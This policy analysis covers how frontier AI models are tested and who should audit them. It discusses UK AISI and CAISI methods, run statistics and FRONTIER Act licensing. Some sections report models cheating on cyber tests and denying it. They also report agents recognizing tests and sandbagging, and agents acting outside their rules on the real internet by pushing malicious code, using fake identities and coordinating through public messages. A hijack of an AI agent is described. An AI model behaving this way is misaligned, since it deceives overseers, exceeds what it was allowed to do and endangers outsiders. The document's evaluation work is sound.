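A model may fail a test because it had too little time or poor tools. Testers supply a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. They also set a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expects a larger budget would have produced better results.

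UK AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that it uses a much smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. A fixed budget makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs results from a larger budget, because a criminal group or a foreign government would not stop at 2.5 million tokens.

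CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 used different budgets again, with a cap of 1 million weighted tokens per cyber task. British and American scores are therefore hard to compare unless the institutes agree on a common setup. A badly configured test can also produce a low score. CAISI (2026) guarded against this by first reproducing DeepSeek's published result on a science exam.

### Scoring the runs

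Finding the flag doesn't always show that a model has the skill being tested, because it might have searched the internet for the answer or attacked the computer that runs the test. UK AISI counts such shortcuts as cheating when they go outside the task's scope or break its rules. Every model it checked in its cyber tests tried to cheat at least sometimes, without any prompting. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, since the automated monitor for cheating can miss cases.

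An agency cannot reliably find out whether a model cheated on a test by asking it. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. People therefore have to read the transcripts. UK AISI does this for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. It also warns that pressure for quick results could leave outside evaluators without time for these checks.

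CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why testers should choose their tasks before they see any results. On the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the nine benchmarks in five fields that CAISI committed to in advance, including two that developers could not have trained on, it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known science exam, close to GPT-5.5's 96 percent, but only 44 percent on CAISI's private software-engineering test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

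CAISI combined these scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

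This is a good way to measure how far one country's models trail another's, but it would be a poor basis for a release decision. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, so a model that is mediocre at mathematics but exceptional at hacking could have a modest overall score, which is why a safety review needs a separate score for each danger.

### How many runs are enough?

Mythos Preview's three successes in 10 attempts on its first test suggest a success rate of 30 percent, but luck plays a large part in so few attempts. Statisticians usually give a 95 percent interval, the range of true rates plausible given the result, which here runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would succeed three or more times in 10 about once in 40 tests, and one with a true rate of 65 percent would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely.

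If a model fails every run, testers can rule out any success rate that would make that outcome less than 5 percent likely. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. After 10 failures, testers can rule out rates above about 26 percent, because 0.74^10 is roughly 0.05. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05.

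| Successes | True success rates that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26 percent |
| 2 of 10 | 2.5 to 56 percent |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |
| 20 of 100 | 13 to 29 percent |
| 0 of 300 | Up to 1 percent |

In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Those figures alone are weak evidence of improvement, because two models with the same 45 percent success rate would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had completed it before.

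Testers could run one task 300 times in a 30-day review, since many copies of a model can work at once. Under UK AISI's token budget, those runs would use up to 30 billion tokens, and someone would have to pay for the computing. Checking the transcripts might be slower. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, the 300 transcripts from this one task would take 150 hours, about a month of one person's work. If the developer then repaired the model, the testers would have to start again on the new version.

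An assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives an idea of what testers can do in a week. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint report on 23 July, even though the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing assessments in June. The institutes ran The Last Ones 10 times and a set of 41 tasks on turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 completed the range once and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to CAISI (2026). It never gained full control of a target in the 41 tasks, but the leading models did so in 20 on average. CAISI called these results preliminary, but they showed that Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. Even if it had failed all 10 attempts on the range, its true success rate could still have been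 one in four.

A short review is therefore much better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. Testers can use the time well by building their tasks before they receive the model and concentrating runs where the answer is unclear. UK AISI has published a free tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

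Even 300 clean runs might not reassure an official. If each attack had a 1 percent chance of success, a criminal who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. More runs cannot correct for an unrealistic task either. Testers could run The Last Ones a thousand times and measure the model's success rate precisely, but still know little about how it would perform against a network with guards.

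### Comparing the result with a limit

Suppose the company in the previous section's example had to keep its model's success rate on the hospital network below 10 percent, and its testers found a rate of one in five. If that meant 2 successes in 10 attempts, the true rate could be above or below the limit. With 20 successes in 100, it would almost certainly be above. A rule would have to state who has the burden of proof. A developer that had to show the rate was below 10 percent could do so with 29 runs in which the model never succeeded. If the government had to show that the rate was above 10 percent, two successes in 10 runs would not be enough, and the model would stay on the market.

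The rule would also need to specify the token budget, the tools and whether the safeguards are on, because changing any of these can affect the result more than switching models does. Outsiders cannot check whether the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 specifies them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's benchmarks. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

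UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the test range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI did not give the model a pass or fail, so a regulator would still have to decide whether that ability justified holding back the model, and how much weight to give the safeguards on the public version.

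The report should name the exact version the testers used. Epoch AI, a research organization, traced part of a public argument about Mythos Preview to people discussing different versions of it. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the one Anthropic gave to outside partners was much stronger. If a developer submitted an early version for review, the report could be accurate about that version but not describe the developer's product. In its guidance AI 800-3, NIST also argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis, which would help readers see whether a claimed difference between two models might be luck.

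### Test recognition

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. It may also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Models may be able to recognize tests in practice. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an agent, a model that can take actions on its own, in a sandbox and tried to hide who ran the sandbox. The agent still named the institute, inferred the identity of a staff member and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

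Testers can make a test look more like ordinary work and remove clues from the system that would reveal the test. They can also search reasoning traces for signs of suspicion, but this method may be unreliable. In UK AISI's work on cheating, models often did not mention the forbidden action in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down any reasoning for it. With access to the weights, testers can also retrain a model on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hide a skill. UK AISI has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, but an agency could not assume any of them would catch every case.

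The agency could also monitor a model after testing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company, and that the most concerning behavior appeared only in that later use. The institute still considers testing before release necessary, but it would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing their authorization regularly.

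A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested undermines loss-of-control tests the most, because they depend on what the model chooses to do. If a model refrains from deceiving anyone in a simulation, testers cannot tell how it would behave outside. Mythos Preview's takeover of the network, however, is evidence of ability whether or not the model knew that the network was fake.

### Running out of hard tasks

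Models are also becoming too capable for the existing tests. UK AISI estimates how long each task in its cyber suite takes a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend.

It is hard to say how much better, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. METR, a research nonprofit that makes similar estimates for software work, says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If a model solves every task in a suite, the results can show only its minimum ability.

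That minimum is still useful if it is already above the danger threshold. An agency can require strong safeguards without knowing whether a model can complete hacking tasks that would take an expert 20 hours or 200. But it needs harder tasks to see whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, or whether it can beat a bank's defenses. UK AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack. The work is slow because someone has to design each network, and human experts have to attempt the long tasks to establish how difficult they are. UK AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

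### Harm from the test itself

In late July 2026, UK AISI compared two cyber ranges using seven models in a total of 122 runs. The 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet described earlier came from 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used the false GitHub identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

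The testers had given the models internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. The institute noticed on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The institute stopped everything within an hour.

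The incident also undermines the calculations for repeated runs, which are valid only if one run does not affect another. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A success in one of those later runs would partly have been the earlier agent's work.

Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause. It attributes four of them to cyber tests built by one outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model in that position could mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Similarly, UK AISI is unsure when its agents understood they were acting on real people. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also began with a cyber evaluation.

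UK AISI now requires testers to justify any internet access. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These precautions make tests less realistic, so a model that cannot download a tool may look less capable than it is. A simulated internet can restore some of that realism. In the September tests of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI could watch supply-chain attacks run to completion because every target was fake. But a simulation also gives the model more opportunities to detect that its environment is fake.

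## Should government staff or licensed private auditors do the checking?

Congress is considering both options. Hawley and Blumenthal would assign the testing to the Energy Department, and Gottheimer and Lawler would assign it to the NSA. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on government-licensed private firms hired by the largest developers. Private firms can pay for scarce specialists and change their methods quickly, but a firm that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Evidence from credit rating and pollution auditing suggests that this bias is real. In pollution auditing, the bias shrank sharply once companies no longer chose or paid their auditors, a change that the FRONTIER Act does not require.

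### How the licensing scheme would work

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the firm that does a large developer's yearly compliance audit doesn't need a license. Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), which does need one. A company that followed a weak safety framework would pass the compliance audit but should fail the IVO's assessment.

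The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, under rules due within 180 days of enactment. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would follow up on repairs and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Companies already in the top tier would have a year to hire an IVO, starting the day the first one with room for a client gets its license, so some might have no IVO until 18 months or more after enactment.

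The IVO can demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff when its work reasonably requires them. The developer may impose security rules, but the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get it softened before officials see it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

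The IVO must compare benefits and risks, as described earlier, to decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Suppose a model brings $5 billion in benefits a year and could enable a cyberattack costing $1 trillion. If the IVO puts the yearly chance of that attack at 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. At 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network, but they can't determine from that which probability is right. Two honest IVOs could disagree, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

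If an IVO decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must say so in a new report within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may then issue an emergency order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the AI industry.

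### The argument for a market

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check whether they achieved the outcomes.

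Supporters expect such firms to adapt faster than an agency that has to write a rule, take comments and defend it in court. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the June draft calls IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". In Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests. She says that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and that the best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. She argues that a legal duty to hire verifiers would draw money and talent into the field. Fathom, where Hadfield helped develop the IVO model, adds that the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work does not hold up.

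The speed argument is stronger against written rules than against government testers, who reported on Kimi K3 within a week of its release. An IVO would also have less freedom than an ordinary company, because it could lose its license if it departed from its approved plan in a way that harmed its work.

The government must also be able to tell which verifiers do well. If an IVO were lax about a common harm, such as billing errors, complaints would soon show it. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax IVO and a strict one might have identical records for years. The Under Secretary would have to judge them by their methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme is supposed to bring in from outside.

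### Paid by the company under audit

Illinois has passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires audits of frontier developers. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", and the company they audit pays them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, predicts a race to the bottom, in which auditors win clients by causing the least trouble. The law gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, and he doubts the state could run such a complex program anyway, so he doesn't blame the drafting.

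Bullock thought the June draft of the federal bill could avoid this, because it let CAISI license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules. The July bill keeps those protections for IVOs, under the new Under Secretary. But the yearly compliance audit, which applies to more companies, relies on wording much like that of the Illinois law, which the bill would override. The bill bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer, as well as pay that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor can still be lenient because it wants next year's contract.

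Credit rating offers a test of whether ratings depend on who pays for them. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate, but the timing is hard to explain without the fees.

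The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the state regulator. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system, in which the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and other teams repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were accurate.

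Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

An outside reviewer can criticize a company that controls its access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in an Anthropic risk report and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a staff survey Anthropic used as evidence had a small sample. But METR is a nonprofit, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a commercial firm competing for IVO contracts would behave.

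### Possible remedies

Congress could copy the Gujarat system by having the agency collect fees from developers and randomly assign each one an IVO. But the experiment introduced random assignment, pooled fees and repeat measurements together, so how much each contributed to the improvement is unknown. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than catastrophic risk, and random assignment does little if only two or three firms have licenses.

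The proposal would probably meet resistance, too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law called for a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. States now face the same choice. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his colleagues are considering compulsory AI audits and how to handle the conflict of interest when companies select and pay the auditor. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure.

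The FRONTIER Act already allows something like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, since the Under Secretary may order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Auditors in Gujarat knew that their work might be checked at random, so this power would probably be a stronger deterrent if officials used it routinely and gave the repeat assessment to a different IVO.

Rotation would force a developer to change auditors after a set period, so no auditor could count on keeping the client. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years, and the European Union generally requires a change of firm after ten. The GAO studied mandatory changes of firm in 2003 and concluded that they might not be the most efficient way to improve audits. Most of the largest accounting firms expected the first year with a new client to cost over 20 percent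 more than later years, and a new auditor knows less about the company. Losing the previous auditor's knowledge could be a serious problem in AI, where an auditor may need months to understand how a developer trains its models.

The bill's main remedy is revoking an IVO's license. The Under Secretary must do so if models the IVO verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives IVOs a reason to document every weakness they find. The threat of revocation is less credible when there are few firms. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its work for Enron, only four large firms remained to audit America's biggest companies. If two IVOs served all the top developers, revoking one license could leave half of them without an auditor.

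Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries, where the victim or their representative must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse to assess a model that could do billions of dollars in damage. But the immunity also protects careless IVOs.

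### What government testers can do better

Government testers don't depend on fees from developers, and they can use national-security information. Private auditors can also hold security clearances, as defense contractors' employees do, but the government decides what to tell them.

Public testers have also found flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent and took control in about half its attempts. This would have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. The case shows that CAISI's testers are skilled, but it doesn't show what happens when a company resists, because OpenAI had volunteered for this work.

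In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for nuclear safety and life sciences. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. Under public oversight, private firms could handle audits of management and security, and tests that need only the model's answers. People are the main shortage, and even with this division of work, Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees.

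Government staff also answer to politicians, who can stop them from publishing, as happened to CAISI in June. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish redacted IVO reports even if the White House objected. An earlier version of Amodei's proposal, also from June, combines the two approaches. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could accelerate those risks, and a government agency would act on the results.

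Public and private testers both depend on access to developers' systems. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, warned in May that without more access, neither group may be able to verify claims about loss of control for much longer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, are meant to follow training and internal use that a test before release would miss. No law yet sets the terms of their access, so the arrangements show what developers will grant by negotiation.

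Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

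The next dispute was over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over this, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information. The same month, OpenAI fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

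Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in the lowest. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms.

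| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
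| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI concedes that this examination is narrower than METR's own proposal. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor.

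OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on its requests for more access. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. He adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the first thing the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would examine.

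Critics also say that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and may speak freely only with approved staff, though assessors may ask to speak with other employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, according to an NPR story carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce was not due to start until early December, so its six-week assessment will not end before mid-January.

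Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the original promise. The company compares it to the permanent examiners regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and they report to an authority that can give the bank orders. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could demand an IVO's full report, though the developer would still choose the IVO.

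## How can safety standards keep up with the models?

Government testers and private auditors both need standards to check models against. An American agency often takes more than a year to write a binding standard, and models can change a great deal in that time. Congress can help by putting broad duties in the statute and letting an agency revise the details. But the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its threshold of 10^26 training operations, not lower it, even though developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less computing.

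### Rules and principles

A rule prescribes specific conduct, such as driving no faster than 70 miles per hour. A principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", sets an aim and leaves people to work out how to meet it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. A rule might require developers to use a named protocol to test every model for dangerous capabilities, while a principle might require only that models be "safe and secure".

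Rules give companies certainty and are cheap to enforce. American biosafety guidelines, for example, set containment measures for each class of germ, including where a laboratory should put its sinks. But rules go out of date, and companies may follow them without making anything safer. If a rule had fixed the budget for cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens, the amount UK AISI uses to track progress, a developer could comply even if its model became far more dangerous with 100 million tokens.

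Principles adapt better, but a company can satisfy a vague one by doing very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's transparency law by publishing a minimal safety framework that describes its practices in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and moving toward rules as knowledge improves, while regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies apply the principles. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have different incentives from the public. They also assume that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that anyone who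 rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

The last assumption is more likely to hold for OpenAI than for a startup that has just trained its first large model. The assumption about regulators also depends on the subject. Cyber testing has matured enough that an agency could already require, for example, a test with the safeguards off and a report of the token budget. Nobody could write an equally precise rule for loss of control. The choice therefore has to be made duty by duty, as Schuett and colleagues also say.

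The FRONTIER Act mixes rules and principles. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is a rule, while the test it gives auditors, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is a very broad principle. Its requirements for safety frameworks fall in between, because the bill lists nine subjects that a framework must cover but leaves the minimum requirements to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

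### How an American agency makes a rule

The Under Secretary would have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal rulemaking. The agency first publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then has to consider the comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. White House staff also review important rules before the proposal and again before the final version, and each review can take up to 90 days.

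Companies and other affected groups can then sue. A court can strike down a rule if the agency skipped a required step, failed to explain its decision or went beyond the powers Congress gave it. Later amendments go through the same process. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that public consultation makes it harder for the industry to capture the regulator, and that companies can plan around rules that do not change suddenly.

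*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made the question of an agency's powers more important. Herring fishermen had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The statute let the government require observers but did not say whether herring fishermen had to pay them. For 40 years, under *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but judges decide how far it extends.

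An AI agency would face similar disputes. If Congress directed it to "oversee" frontier developers, the agency might require them to host and pay for resident evaluators. A court could well rule that Congress had never authorized it to impose that expense.

The FRONTIER Act is more specific, and the Under Secretary could probably require every safety framework to explain how the company tests models without safeguards. A national limit on dangerous capabilities would be legally riskier. If the Under Secretary prohibited the release of any model that broke into a test hospital network more than 10 percent of the time, a company could argue that Congress had left the limit to the company. The U.S. House text refers to risk thresholds "utilized by such developer".

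Bullock raised a related problem with the June draft, which was unclear about what happens when an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate. The agency might have tried to fill the gap by regulation, but he noted that courts have been skeptical of agencies reading their powers so broadly, and he preferred that Congress write the power into the law. The July bill gives the agency a firmer basis by providing for rules on mandatory corrective action.

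### The 180-day deadlines

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules on the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, all three would be due on 28 August. Two full White House reviews would take up the entire 180 days, leaving no time to draft the rules or read public comments.

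The office would also have to hire its staff in that time. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the bill relies heavily on an official whose position it creates in a single line of the definitions. Experience with a similar law suggests that the deadlines are optimistic. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology noted in June 2026 that the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

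Some missed deadlines would do more harm than others. Large developers would still have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, but the frameworks would only have to cover the subjects listed in the bill, so one as thin as xAI's might be enough. A delay in the licensing rules would matter more, because it would also postpone the largest developers' duty to hire a licensed auditor.

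At the rate UK AISI measured in February 2026, the length of cyber task that models can complete multiplies by about 2.4 every 180 days, or nearly sixfold in a year. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the framework rules at least once a year. With models changing that fast, a list of particular tests would probably become outdated between reviews, but a rule about how a company must choose and update its tests could still work.

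### A threshold that loses its meaning

The threshold of 10^26 operations becomes outdated as developers find better training methods and data, which let them reach the same ability with less computing each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is close to a threefold improvement a year, though plausible rates ranged from just under 2 to just over 5 times. The estimate is based on how well models up to 2023 predicted text, so the computing needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

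If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations now will need 10^26 / g^t after t years. The requirement falls to a tenth after log 10 / log g years, which is about 2.1 years if g is 3 and 1.3 years if g is 6.

| Time after enactment | What the bills schedule | Operations needed at 3 times a year | Operations needed at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | FRONTIER Act rules due | 5.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
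| 1 year | First safety frameworks due | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | First review of the FRONTIER Act threshold due | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 7 years | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program ends | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^20 |

The hypothetical model described earlier took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. At the slower rate, a competitor could match it a year later with 10^26. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the competitor's equally dangerous model could fall outside it.

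The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a power to increase the threshold, and the bill's text provides only for increases. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the figures for computing, revenue and spending. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

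The same section requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold. An official might claim that this instruction implies a power to do so, but the word "increase" is hard to read that way, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide the question for itself.

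The agency would need to be able to move the threshold up or down. One reason to raise it is that the largest training runs keep growing, and by 2029 a model trained with 10^26 operations may be ordinary. If most of the danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, the agency should concentrate on the newest models and stop burdening companies that are years behind. But the bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, and a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after better models appear. For some dangers, such as hacking, defenses may improve enough to justify a higher threshold.

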